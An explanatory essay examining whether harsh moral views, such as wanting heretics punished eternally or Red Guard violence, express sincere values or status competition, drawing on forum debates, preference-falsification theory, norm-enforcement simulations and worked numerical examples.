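# Do Harsh Moral Views, Such as Wanting Heretics Punished Forever, Express People's Values or Their Competition for Status?

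## The question and where it comes from

People in many places and periods have expressed the moral view that others should suffer severely, for example that a heretic deserves endless torment, or that a schoolteacher from the wrong kind of family deserves a beating. According to one hypothesis, expressing such views is largely a way of competing for status, and the views are poor evidence of what people really valued. Critics reply that many of those people meant what they said. The debate usually focuses on two historical cases, the Christian treatment of heretics and China's Cultural Revolution.

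### Two historical examples

A heretic, in Christian usage, is a baptised person who persists in rejecting a doctrine of the church. The Gospel of Matthew warns of eternal punishment for the wicked, and in the early fifth century the theologian Augustine of Hippo argued at length against fellow Christians who expected the torments of hell to end. In 1442 the Council of Florence declared that heretics would go into everlasting fire unless they joined the Catholic Church before death. Authorities also punished heretics during their lives. In 1022 King Robert II of France had a group of clergy and lay people burned at Orléans, the first recorded burning for heresy in medieval western Europe. The Fourth Lateran Council of 1215 required secular rulers to clear their lands of heretics, and in the 1230s Pope Gregory IX began to appoint inquisitors, judges who sought out heretics, pressed them to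 recant, and handed those who refused to the secular authorities for execution. Protestants also killed heretics, including Michael Servetus, who was burned in Geneva in 1553 for denying the Trinity. Executions became rare during the seventeenth century. One of the last victims was Cayetano Ripoll, a Spanish schoolteacher hanged by the authorities in Valencia in 1826.

The Cultural Revolution was a political campaign that Mao Zedong, chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, launched in May 1966 against people he accused of wanting to restore capitalism. Students formed militant groups called the Red Guards, and schools and universities stopped teaching. The party had long before given every family a class label, which children inherited. Families of workers, poor peasants, soldiers, party officials and revolutionary martyrs were "red", while those of landlords, rich peasants, counter-revolutionaries,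 "bad elements" and rightists were "black". At public denunciations called struggle sessions, crowds forced the accused to confess, bow or kneel, and wear placards or tall paper hats. The crowds often beat them as well. On 5 August 1966, students at a girls' school in Beijing beat their deputy head, Bian Zhongyun, to death. Two weeks later Mao greeted huge crowds of Red Guards in Tiananmen Square. Rival factions were soon fighting one another, and in 1968 Mao sent in soldiers and workers to restore order and sent millions of young people to the countryside. Persecution continued under official direction until 1976, when Mao died and his successors arrested his closest allies. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred thousand to about two million. The party condemned the whole campaign in 1981.

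Some people today hold views of this kind. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that asked 1,084 people whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. Respondents counted as consistent if they agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this fate. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions.

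### Status, games and signals

Status is standing in the eyes of others. People gain it through admiration, which psychologists call prestige, or through fear, which they call dominance. A preacher whose neighbours seek his advice has prestige, and an official who can jail them has dominance. A single act can bring both. A student who denounced a teacher in 1966 might win the admiration of other Red Guards while frightening classmates who had kept quiet.

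A status game is a group's shared rules for what earns and loses standing. The players may take it seriously, and they may not know they are playing. Chess clubs reward winning, and laboratories reward discovery. In a virtue game, people gain standing by displaying morality and lose it through moral lapses. Groups differ in what counts as a display. Fasting counts in a monastery, and reciting Mao's sayings would have counted in a Red Guard unit.

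Signalling means acting in a way that gives other people information about oneself. That information can be accurate, even though "virtue signalling" has become an insult implying that the virtue is fake. A nurse who volunteers for the worst shifts during an epidemic signals devotion to patients, and may also be devoted to them. So the fact that someone has signalled a value doesn't settle whether they hold it.

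An expressed moral view is what a person says or does in public about right and wrong, whatever the reason. A person's true values are what that person really cares about. Historians have plenty of evidence about expressed moral views, in sermons, trial records and wall posters. They have to infer people's true values, and philosophers do not agree on exactly what "true values" means.

### How the debate began

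People have long suspected one another of displaying virtue for status. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus criticises those who pray on street corners so that others will see them. The narrower question of whether the morality of heretic-hunters and Red Guards reflects anyone's true values took its present form on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, raised the subject there in 2019, arguing in a series of comments that virtue signalling deserved far more attention than it was getting. He recommended *Private Truth, Public Lies*, the book in which the economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" for publicly misstating what one wants because of social pressure. Dai's concern came partly from his father, who had lived through the Cultural Revolution and used to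 tell him to look out for the next one. Dai wrote that he had always thought it crazy to worry about this in the West, but no longer thought so.

He tentatively proposed a spiral in which social media, together with a feeling that the enemies within matter more than the enemies abroad, encourages people to signal virtue until, past some threshold, the signalling reinforces itself. Which virtue people signal, often at the expense of others, is largely an accident of history. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that moral change follows a fairly predictable course as societies grow richer. They turn against slavery, torture and war, and these changes last. Dai answered that Russia and China had adopted communism while extremely poor. The commenter accepted that another cultural revolution could well happen, but expected the longer trends to resume afterwards. They were arguing about how stable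 public morality is, and did not yet ask what the participants in such an episode truly value.

Dai came closer to that question in 2021 with a post called "Morality is Scary". Many of his fellow forum members, he wrote, assumed that people know they are confused about morality and are willing to reason their way towards their real values. He thought this was true of moral philosophers but few others. To describe everyone else, he quoted several pages of *The Status Game*, by the journalist Will Storr. "We use our displays of morality to manufacture status," Storr writes, and he cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. Storr does not think people do this cynically. He says that they feel good about moral acts they perform in private because they enjoy the approval of an imaginary audience, and that each society's moral rules seem to its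 members as real as physical facts. His example is the novelist Arthur Koestler, who described joining the Communist Party in 1931 as a rapture in which every question had an answer.

The first replies exposed an ambiguity about whom the hypothesis covers. One reader objected that Dai seemed to divide people into those who reason about morality and those who compete over it, when moral philosophers compete too, in a group that awards status for different things. Dai agreed. If the reader is right, the hypothesis applies to kind and moderate moral views as much as to cruel ones, and to the views of the people who proposed it. Anyone who dismisses the Red Guard's morality because it won her status therefore needs a further reason to keep their own.

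The example of the heretics comes from Thomas Cederborg, another writer on the forum. He imagined a powerful AI that carries out what humanity jointly wants, at a time when some people are fanatics who want all heretics punished, and argued that such a machine could be worse for most people than extinction. Someone suggested that potential victims could ask for everyone else to forget that they exist. Cederborg replied that this would not help, because the fanatics bear no grudge against anyone in particular. They think it wrong for any heretic to go unpunished, whether or not they know who the heretic is. In his example, then, the fanatics hold their moral demand for its own sake, with no hidden wish for revenge or advancement.

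In the comments under Wei Dai's *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Dai and Cederborg discussed whether real people have ever been like that. In the post, which is about well-meaning people, Dai argues that almost everyone seeks status, including altruists, and that those who care a lot about status will try to appear to do good as well as to do it. Cederborg objected that this leaves out an important source of harm, people who sincerely try to do good, succeed, and produce horrors because their morality requires them. In many cultures, he wrote, people have heard stories in which heretics suffer forever and have felt that this is how the world ought to work. He added that a movement's desire for power is not decisive evidence that it is insincere, since nobody can enforce moral purity on a reluctant population without power.

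Dai's answer states the status hypothesis most clearly. He said that the apparent morality of eternal torture for heretics, like that of the Cultural Revolution, was "largely a product of status games". He saw "a big chance" that such values were some kind of error rather than people's true values, though he was unsure and would not want to rely on it. He made an exception for the Chinese who supported communism before 1949, because he thought most of them wanted a modern country with a good economy and good government.

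Cederborg did not accept that harsh moral views were only about status. He pointed to private diaries in which people considered at length whether they themselves deserved hell, and seem to have assumed that heretics did. He also saw two problems with this evidence. Other people sometimes read diaries, and a diarist might work up remorse in writing to show it more convincingly in company. He also expected that people who said similar things about heretics had quite different motives.

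The disagreement remains open. In a later comment on another forum, Dai again called morality "in large part a status game". He suggested that so few people discuss this because talking about status lowers one's own status, since nobody wants to admit to taking up a moral position to gain status. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, also covers how status games distort morally important decisions.

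### What "only status" can mean

Dai claims, in reply to Cederborg, that competition for status produced these attitudes and that they are probably mistakes, not part of people's true values. The second claim does not follow from the first. A boy may take up the piano to impress his friends and still play alone every evening at forty. Status explains why he started, but it would be odd to tell him that he does not really care for music. Concluding that a value is false because of its origin requires a further argument about what makes a value someone's own.

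The phrase "it is only status" blurs this because people use it for several states of mind. They might say it, for example, about a Red Guard who shouts at a struggle session that her teacher is a class enemy and deserves his beating.

She may be knowingly pretending. In that case, she thinks the teacher is harmless, but she has seen what happens to students who stay silent, or she wants a place among the unit's leaders. This is the simplest form of what Kuran calls preference falsification.

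She may instead be deceiving herself. In that case, she sincerely believes she hates the man as she shouts, but she believes it because it serves her standing. Underneath, she cares about something else, perhaps her own safety or her friends' good opinion. Dai suggests a milder case in *Managing risks while trying to do good*, where altruists who care about status play down the dangers of their projects to others and perhaps to themselves.

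Or she may hold the value she expresses. Her classmates praised zeal and shamed softness until she came to want class enemies punished for its own sake, and she would still want it if nobody ever knew she did. Psychologists call this internalisation, in which people come to want for its own sake what they first did for reward or approval. Competition for status explains her attitude whether she pretends or not, but here she holds the value. Another commenter on Dai's post suggested that pretence can also turn into belief if people keep it up often enough in daily life.

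A similarly worded evolutionary claim is that humans have moral feelings because, over many generations, those feelings helped their ancestors compete for status. This may be true, but it has no bearing on whether a particular Red Guard or inquisitor was sincere. Parental love presumably spread because it helped children survive, but that doesn't mean parents are pretending to love their children.

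### Three views

On the pretence view, people express values they do not hold, knowingly or through self-deception, because doing so benefits them. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, defended a version of this view in the discussion of "Morality is Scary". She wrote that people's values are largely genetic and that social life determines which values they pretend to have.

On the formation view, competition for status creates values that people then really hold. Storr's account of moral rules that feel like facts to the people who live by them fits this view.

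On the sincerity view, people condemned others harshly mainly because of honest beliefs and moral motives. An inquisitor who believed heresy sent souls to hell, or a student who believed class enemies were plotting to bring back the landlords, punished people for the reasons he or she gave.

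## The view that people pretend to values they do not hold

Vanessa Kosoy bases her version of the pretence view on the claim that values are "to a large extent genetic and immutable". In her view, neither reasoning about morality nor competing over it changes them, and people choose which values to pretend to have according to how others will respond. A moral philosopher and a Red Guard may therefore want much the same things. Kosoy compares them to players who hold different cards or use different strategies. A student from a "red" family in 1966, for example, was well placed to benefit from displaying class hatred.

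If she is right that genes fix people's values, much public morality is pretence. What people in China said about landlords and teachers changed enormously between 1965 and 1981, but their genes stayed the same. On her view, their values therefore stayed the same too, and only the values they professed changed.

The argument depends on the word "immutable". Genes might instead dispose children to take on the values of the people around them, much as genes let children learn a language without determining whether it is Chinese or French. Kosoy did not defend her premise at length. When Dai asked for a fuller explanation, she said she had considered writing one, and pointed to Robin Hanson's work on signalling, the psychologist Julian Jaynes's theory of consciousness, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on "belief in belief". That is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for thinking that one ought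 to believe something, which people can mistake for believing it.

She wrote that most people give some weight to the happiness of others but spread it very unequally, and she does not claim that they are kind underneath. Dai replied that where people give others little weight, that weight has not stopped them from committing atrocities in the name of morality, and she agreed. So the Red Guard who shouts for her teacher's beating may care little about punishing class enemies or about the teacher, in which case she gives up very little by shouting.

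### Motives people hide from themselves

Many people accused of faking moral outrage would sincerely deny it. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue that people pursue selfish aims, including status, while keeping those aims out of their own awareness. They reason that other people are good at spotting liars, and someone who doesn't know his real motive cannot give it away.

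Part of their evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Experimenters showed an instruction to walk to only the right half of one such patient's brain. He got up, and when they asked why, he immediately said that he wanted a drink. The left half, which controls speech, had not seen the instruction. He did not know that he was making up a reason, so he was not lying. The experiment shows that people can sincerely give false reasons for what they do, but it gives no grounds for thinking that the real reason is usually status.

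Hanson's evidence is the mismatch between what people say an activity is for and how they go about it. In blog posts collected as *Our Motives*, he makes claims such as "Politics isn't about Policy", meaning that another purpose drives the activity more than the one people usually name. High school students happily elect class presidents with little idea of what policies a president could influence, so he concludes that they are really deciding which social group ranks highest. He also asks why companies use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, for small technical questions but avoid it for their biggest decisions. His explanation is that executives want room to justify whatever favours them and their allies, and need it mainly for decisions at their own level. If they simply disliked mathematics, they would presumably avoid it for small questions too.

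This is a reasonable way to look for hidden motives, but a mismatch can have other causes. Executives may wrongly think that big decisions involve too many things nobody can measure. An inquisitor whose methods saved few souls may likewise have misunderstood how to save them.

Hanson's account also complicates the pretence view. His typical human, "homo hypocritus", needs to believe what his associates believe, often against his own evidence, and to show them that he does. Stories and music help because they affect beliefs and moods that he cannot fully control. Hanson suggests that this is why people recoil from anyone unmoved by stories, since such a person could fake loyalty. But a man who came to hate heretics through years of sermons and hymns really does hate them. He is a pretender only if he has some other underlying aim that would override his hatred if the two conflicted.

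### What a public statement pays

In Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification, people know what they want but say something else. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". A public preference is what the person conveys to others.

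Kuran distinguishes three payoffs from a public statement. The intrinsic payoff comes from what society ends up doing, the expressive payoff from speaking one's mind, and the reputational payoff from how others respond. Rasmusen (1996), in his *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates them with a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that 0 means leaving heretics alone and 100 means burning them all. A man would like society to choose 30 and would feel most honest saying so, but his neighbours would treat him best if he said 70. If he cares about all three payoffs, he will probably say a number in between, and anyone who takes it as his real opinion will think him harsher than he is.

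One voice seldom changes what a society does, so the intrinsic payoff has little effect on what people say. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), an earlier paper on revolutions, Kuran leaves it out altogether. Two parties there compete over the social order, one standing for position 0 and the other for position 1. A person with private preference *x* chooses a public preference *y* to maximise

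*V* = *R*(*y*) + *N*(1 − |*x* − *y*|)

Here *R* is the reputational payoff, which grows with the share of people publicly on the same side. *N* is the payoff from integrity, which shrinks as *x* and *y* move further apart. Kuran assumes that people who back neither side get no reputational payoff. He calls this an extreme simplification, but defends it by arguing that political parties treat independent-minded members harshly.

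The integrity term means that people in the model are not pure opportunists. As the fall of Iran's Shah became more likely in 1978, many of his supporters went over to Ayatollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution, but not all at once. Some held out at great danger to themselves even after the Shah had gone. Kuran's explanation is that those who privately preferred the Shah most strongly had the most to lose by lying.

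Kuran uses the model to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Even Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran's later paper *Now out of Never* gives the same explanation for the fall of communism in Eastern Europe: people who hid their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. If much of the public support was false, we would expect a sudden collapse. But such a collapse is weaker evidence of false support than it looks, because people may also change their minds quickly when a government starts to lose.

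### A norm that ten people support and eight dislike

In a hypothetical village of ten people, everyone says in public that heretics deserve endless torment, but only two of them, Ida and Jakob, believe it. Each villager gains one point of goodwill from every other villager who publicly takes the same side. A villager who says the opposite of what they think loses points of integrity, and some villagers mind lying more than others.

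| Villagers | Private view of the norm | Cost of lying | Speak against it once this many others have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Bruno | Oppose | 8 | 1 |
| Clara, David | Oppose | 6 | 2 |
| Emma, Felix | Oppose | 4 | 3 |
| Greta, Hans | Oppose | 2 | 4 |
| Ida | Support | 6 | 8 |
| Jakob | Support | 10 | Never |

The last column gives each villager's threshold, which follows from the payoffs. While everyone supports the norm, Anna gains 9 points of goodwill for saying she agrees and loses 8 for lying, which leaves her with 1. She would get 0 if she spoke out alone, so she says she agrees. Nobody else would do better by speaking out alone either. The norm could last for years, and a visitor would report that the whole village wants heretics tormented.

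Then the villagers accuse Anna's brother of heresy, and she now loses 10 points if she lies. Agreeing would leave her with −1, so she speaks out. Bruno can now get 1 point by joining her or 0 by continuing to lie, so he joins her. With two people against the norm, Clara and David change sides, followed by Emma and Felix, and then Greta and Hans. Ida still thinks heretics deserve torment, but with eight neighbours against her she does better by hiding it. Only Jakob still defends the norm. Before the collapse, ten people supported it in public and two in private. Afterwards nine oppose it in public and eight in private, so the new consensus also includes one person who is pretending.

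Suppose Bruno had lost only 6 points by lying, not 8. He would have stayed silent when Anna spoke, and the others would have had no reason to speak either. Private opinions in the two villages are nearly the same, and nobody could have told the villages apart beforehand. Kuran argues that such a collapse seems inevitable in hindsight because it exposes hidden grievances, which historians can then use to explain it.

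The voting experiment in *Threshold Disclosure* gives this view some support. Its participants had reason to hide their support for a controversial option. Under a rule that disclosed individual votes depending on a threshold, they voted much as people did under full anonymity. The rule revealed the votes of a third of them, including some who had backed the controversial option.

### Why people enforce a norm they dislike

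The villagers only had to agree, but people at struggle sessions and heresy trials also accused others and demanded their punishment. That is harder to explain if they privately wished the norm would disappear. The sociologists Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, suggest that people who conform to win approval worry that others will see through them. Punishing someone else is an easy way to look sincere, because an opportunist seems to have no reason to do it. They call this false enforcement. Their examples include witch hunts, in which accused people could save themselves only by naming others.

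To find out whether false enforcement could spread through a population that dislikes the norm, they simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each of whom could see only eight neighbours. Five were true believers who always obeyed the norm, whatever the pressure. The other 995 opposed it, with a strength of conviction between 0 and 0.38 on a scale where the believers had 1. Two rules governed the opponents' behaviour:

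- An opponent obeys the norm if the share of neighbours enforcing it, minus the share enforcing the opposite, is greater than the strength of her conviction.
- She also enforces it on others if that figure is greater than her conviction plus 0.125, the cost of enforcing. With eight neighbours, this means that it takes about one more enforcer to make her enforce than to make her obey.

Almost everyone ended up obeying when Centola and colleagues put the five believers next to one another, but nothing happened when they scattered them at random. An opponent with three believers beside her faces a pressure of three eighths, or 0.375. That is enough to make her enforce the norm if her conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two thirds of the opponents. She then adds to the believers' pressure on her own neighbours, and enforcement spreads outwards. Eventually the believers can stop enforcing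 the norm because the opponents enforce it.

An equal number of immovable opponents could not stop the spread. When people's decisions included some randomness, the spread could begin with no believers. But it failed when everyone could see everyone else, because five believers are a tiny fraction of a thousand people. Links between distant parts of the grid also hindered it. The mechanism therefore fits closed groups, such as a village or a school class, better than an open society.

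When Centola and colleagues also let false enforcers become real believers, the norm collapsed, though one might expect such conversions to make it more secure. Pretenders in the model keep enforcing the norm for as long as they need to prove they are sincere, but believers enforce it only when they see people breaking it. Converts surrounded by obedient neighbours therefore stop enforcing, and the remaining opponents feel less pressure and stop complying.

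The simulation shows that a few fanatics and many pretenders could sustain a cruel norm, but it can't show that this happened anywhere. The result also depends on opponents having weak convictions, which average only 0.19. Weak conviction fits Kosoy's view that people care little about many of those around them, but it is a doubtful assumption about students who had to beat a teacher they liked. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that it may be "nearly impossible to find convincing evidence" that a norm's supporters are impostors, although later researchers have looked for false enforcement in the laboratory.

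Surveys offer some indirect evidence. Centola and colleagues cite work by the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman, who found that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. People who make this mistake may conform to a majority that doesn't exist. The finding shows that public support can exceed private support, but not how much of the public support was false, since many whites did support segregation.

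Conformity may also be sincere. Rasmusen asks what happens if people learn what they want from the opinions of others, whose judgement they trust more than their own. A peasant who agrees with his priest about heretics for this reason is not pretending. Researchers can sometimes rule this explanation out. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after actors had all given an obviously wrong answer, and his subjects went along with the actors about a third of the time. Centola and colleagues note that the false answers disappeared when participants could answer anonymously, so the actors had not persuaded them. But Asch's subjects could see which line was longer, while a peasant had no such way to check what heretics deserve.

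### What a display earns when everyone is pretending

*Acceptable Discourse* proposes that people feel pressure to express popular opinions because others treat opinions as evidence of a person's values. The main objection to the pretence view is that opinions can be evidence of values only if people who hold those values are more likely to express them. Economists and biologists explain how this can happen with the idea of a costly signal, an act that is harder for those who lack the quality it signals. If a pretender can denounce a neighbour as easily as a zealot can, a denunciation is not evidence of the denouncer's values.

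A hypothetical village has 100 people, ten of whom are zealots who really want heretics punished. The villagers give 10 points of esteem to someone they are certain is a zealot, and proportionately less when they are unsure. The burden of denouncing a heretic is equivalent to losing 2 points for a zealot and 6 for anyone else, because the others have to overcome pity and shame. If all 100 people denounce heretics, a denouncer has a one in ten chance of being a zealot and earns 1 point. The other 90 are pretending and each lose 5 points overall, so they drop out until only six remain alongside the ten zealots. Most of the people still denouncing heretics therefore mean it. The six pretenders continue because a denunciation now earns 6.25 points, slightly more than the 6 they lose, and a seventh pretender would bring the reward down to 5.9.

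Without any zealots, a denunciation would earn no esteem once the villagers understood the situation, and nobody would give up 6 points to make one. Pretence depends on having sincere people to imitate. More people can gain by pretending when they give up less to do it. If pretending took 3 points instead of 6, 23 pretenders could join the ten zealots and still gain. The pretence view is therefore more plausible for words, which are easy to say, than for acts that a person without the value would find horrible.

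Defenders of the view can reply that the calculation leaves out what happens to people who stay silent. If the villagers treat silence as a sign of heresy, a silent person might lose 8 points. With all 100 people denouncing heretics, a pretender ends up with −5 by joining in and −8 by staying silent, so everyone joins in, even though the villagers can now learn almost nothing about a person from a denunciation. Everyone would join in even without zealots, since −6 is still better than −8. Kuran makes a similar point about riots in *Private and Public Preferences* (1990). A person may join a riot against the government because they think it dangerous to stay out, even if they don't want a new government.

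If none of the villagers cares about heresy, they still need a reason to punish silence. In false enforcement, the reason is that each villager is afraid of looking lukewarm if he leaves a silent neighbour alone. Where everyone speaks, villagers also have little experience of what silent neighbours are like, so nothing corrects their suspicion of them.

This reply defends the pretence view by changing the motive. On this version, the villagers act mainly from fear of losing their standing, and hardly at all from hope of gaining more. Fear explains well why some people repeated the required words and went home, but it explains less well why others volunteered or were crueller than anyone had asked them to be. Fear could explain their behaviour too if each new display of zeal made the previous ones look half-hearted and so raised the minimum for everyone.

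The reply also works best over a short period. Kuran's 1989 model takes private preferences as given, but his later book allows them to change. According to Living Economics' summary of the book, *Private Truths and Public Lies*, he argues that private opinion eventually turns against ideas that people cannot express in public, because those who have never heard an idea may not think of it themselves. The eight villagers who opposed the norm knew they were hiding their views. If Anna had kept quiet for another thirty years, their children might have grown up without hearing anyone question whether heretics deserve endless torment, and sincerely believed that they do.

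## The view that competition for status creates the values people hold

Anna's children would sincerely hold their belief, as firmly as any other, even though it would exist only because their parents had once feared losing their neighbours' goodwill. On the formation view, most people acquire their morality in roughly this way and end up really wanting what their group rewards.

### Storr's account

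Will Storr, whose book *The Status Game* Dai quoted, describes three kinds of status game. People win dominance games by force or threats, success games by skill, and virtue games by showing that they hold the right moral beliefs. In an interview with Thought Economics, he counts ostracism as a form of dominance, so a villager who gets a neighbour shunned for heresy gains status in both the virtue game and the dominance game. He also thinks virtue is the easiest kind of status to win, because dominance provokes resistance and success takes talent, while anybody can publicly challenge someone else's belief.

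Holding the right belief earns a player only a little status. Storr describes a woman who joined the anti-vaccination movement. Believing in a pharmaceutical conspiracy was enough to join, but to gain status she had to leave her child unvaccinated, confront her doctor and tell the other members about it online. Storr calls this "active belief", and it includes policing other people's beliefs. In a church that worked this way, a member would gain a little status by reciting the creed and more by reporting a neighbour who refused to.

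Storr thinks that evolution gave people only a few vague moral instructions, such as to appear virtuous and to favour their own group, and that each society invents the rest. Among the Malagasy people of Madagascar, for example, it is taboo to eat a blind hen or to sleep facing west. People who live by such rules do not experience them as inventions. Storr cites a study in which people found it easier to believe that God could change the laws of physics than that he could change moral facts. He thinks this is because the brain has to turn a confusing world into one it can predict, and when it finds a game that makes sense of experience and offers rewards, it treats the rules as part of reality. A child who learns from the same adults that fire is hot and that heretics deserve to be burned has no obvious reason to treat these as different kinds of claim.

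Someone who only pretends to hold a moral rule has no use for the imaginary audience that Storr describes. A monk who only wanted a reputation for fasting would eat when he was alone, but one who enjoys picturing the abbot's admiration has a reason to fast even in an empty cell. Storr also says that people hide from themselves how much they want status, which sounds like the self-deception in *The Elephant in the Brain*. But on his account people do hold their moral rules, even though they are mistaken about why.

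### What Dai takes from it

Dai contrasted the people Storr describes with a philosopher who imagines a "ghost" version of himself. The ghost has unlimited time and patience, can travel anywhere, and sees other people's lives as vividly as its own. If the ghost told him not to do something, the philosopher would be inclined to listen. In a later comment, Dai wrote that the vast majority of people seem to lack both the raw cognitive ability and the philosophical tradition needed to reflect well on their values.

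He also suggested that when people say they want to become more moral, they may partly mean that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe. A Red Guard who wanted to be a better person might try to feel less pity for her teacher, in which case reflection would make her harsher.

Kosoy assumed that people have fixed values underneath the ones they profess, and Dai asked her how she would find them. If competition for status shaped the Red Guard's values from the start, there may be no gentler values underneath. Dai does not fully commit to this view. He guesses that a morality that endorses eternal torture is an error, which implies a better standard to judge it by, and he says he does not know what his own values are or should be.

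### From copying to conviction

People begin to form values by copying others. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) argues that natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of a group and learn from them. A young hunter who wants to learn from the best hunter needs to spend time near him, so he flatters and defers to him. Newcomers can then see whom others defer to and copy that person too. Storr calls this "copy, flatter, conform".

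A learner often can't tell what makes a great hunter successful. It may be his bow, his tracking or how well he sleeps, so the safest policy is to copy much of what he does, perhaps including his use of a useless charm. In the same way, people who admire a preacher for his learning could also adopt his opinion of heretics.

*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviews mixed evidence for this step, that people preferentially copy the prestigious. In one experiment, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other people had looked at each design. They tended to copy the designs that had attracted attention, although attention was unrelated to a design's score, and they still gave attention as much weight as success once they could see the scores. In another, three- and four-year-olds watched two adults choose between foods, drinks and objects,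 and tended to prefer the choices of the adult to whom bystanders had paid attention. But when children aged two to seven watched adults open a puzzle box, they copied pointless actions just as often from an adult whom others ignored as from one who received attention. Ethnographic texts on leadership in 60 cultures also contain little evidence of such copying, perhaps because earlier anthropologists were not interested in the question. None of this research tested whether people copy cruelty, which may require them to overcome pity, as copying an arrowhead does not.

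*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, from early in human history, approval and disapproval passed norms on by acting as reward and punishment. An apprentice who repeats the preacher's opinion and sees his elders nod will probably repeat it again. However, the paper defines a norm as a regularity in behaviour, which people can follow without believing in it. The view that competition for status creates values still has to explain how the apprentice comes to want what he has learned to say he wants.

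In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also writes about neuroscience, starts from the idea that the brain has built-in rewards, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. One of these, which he calls Approval Reward, makes a person feel good when someone she is dealing with seems pleased with her, and bad when that person seems displeased. The effect is strongest with friends and people she looks up to. Just imagining their reaction also triggers it, though more weakly, and Byrnes thinks people probably do this thousands of times a day.

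He compares this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. He argues that the robot would learn to want her to notice it following the rules and would have no reason to follow them while she was out. On the pretence view, people are like the robot. With Approval Reward, people's own brains respond to their thoughts, so they can feel proud of keeping a rule when nobody is watching.

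The motive may weaken in private, but Byrnes compares it to the fear of a giant spider in a sealed box, which does not vanish as soon as a person realises the spider can't get out. He still expects some people to break rules when they are confident of getting away with it.

Approval also affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If her friends admire walkers, Byrnes expects her to think of walking as what she really wants and of reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if they admire readers. He concludes that the desires people endorse as their "true" ones are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols. If Byrnes is right, asking a Red Guard which of her feelings she stands by would not separate her values from her pursuit of status, because she would stand by the hatred her friends admire and be ashamed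 of her pity.

Approval Reward is a hypothesis that Byrnes supports mostly with everyday examples, and nobody has yet identified the groups of brain cells he traces it to. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a different set of mental mechanisms, with which people pick up the rules around them, obey them and punish those who break them, largely without deliberating. If norms work this way, a person's wish to follow a rule she has already acquired might not depend on anyone's approval, real or imagined.

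By the last step, people defend the rule against others. A reader asked Byrnes why wanting approval would lead anyone to punish. Being honest pleases people who value honesty, but punishing a liar pleases them only if they already see punishment as a sign that the punisher shares that value. Byrnes answered that anger first has ordinary causes. For example, Alice gets angry with her sister Beth because Beth prefers sushi and Alice may miss out on pizza. From many such cases, everyone learns that people get angry at what they think is bad. Carol, who admires Doris, can then get angry with Ella for breaking a rule that Doris likes, and expect Doris to notice. Byrnes adds that once people see someone as an enemy, that person's suffering can feel acceptable or even good, so pity may not stop Carol.

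Carol may work herself up into real anger, in which case she has begun to treat the rule as her own. Or she may act angry while feeling very little, and an onlooker could hardly tell the difference. If she also does not care about the rule, she is engaged in false enforcement.

### When everyone is slightly harsher than average

Copying by itself makes the members of a group more alike but not harsher. They can become harsher when they are ranked against one another, because someone who only matches the others does not stand out. In *How to win the virtue game*, a review of Storr's book, Turner (2021) describes people in tightly closed groups competing to assert extreme positions so that others will think them the most virtuous. Intellectual History's *Should you be Afraid of your Inner Puritan?* calls a similar process a purity spiral, in which people gain status by being "holier than the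 next acolyte" and soon start denouncing others and hunting for heresy.

An example shows how such outbidding can work. The ten members of a congregation each privately think that a heretic deserves five years in prison. Once a year, each of them publicly names a sentence. A member gains 4 points of esteem for every year her sentence exceeds the average of the others, and loses 4 for every year it falls short. She also dislikes exaggerating, so adding one year to the sentence she really thinks is deserved takes away 1 point from her total, adding two takes away 4, and adding three takes away 9.

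If the others all say five, her best choice is to say seven. She gains 8 points of esteem and loses 4 for exaggerating, which leaves her with 4, while either six or eight would leave her with 3. The others make the same calculation, so everyone says seven. Nobody is then above average, so each member loses 4 points for exaggerating and gains no esteem. They all stay at seven because a member who went back to five would avoid that loss but lose 8 points of esteem, and one who went up to eight would gain 4 points of esteem and lose 9 for exaggerating.

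If the members' private opinions never change, the sentences they call for stop rising at seven years. On the formation view, though, people come to believe what they keep saying. Suppose this takes a year. The members then sincerely think seven years is right, so exaggerating now means saying more than seven, and a member can gain status by saying nine.

| Year | Public demand if opinions never change | Private opinion if it catches up each year | Public demand if opinions catch up |
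|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 | 23 | 25 |

By the tenth year the congregation demands 25 years in prison, although no member has ever asked for more than two years above what she thought right. If members' opinions moved only halfway towards what they demanded each year, the demand would still rise by one year of prison annually. Pretence and outbidding together add a fixed amount of exaggeration, so the demanded sentence keeps rising only if members' beliefs also change.

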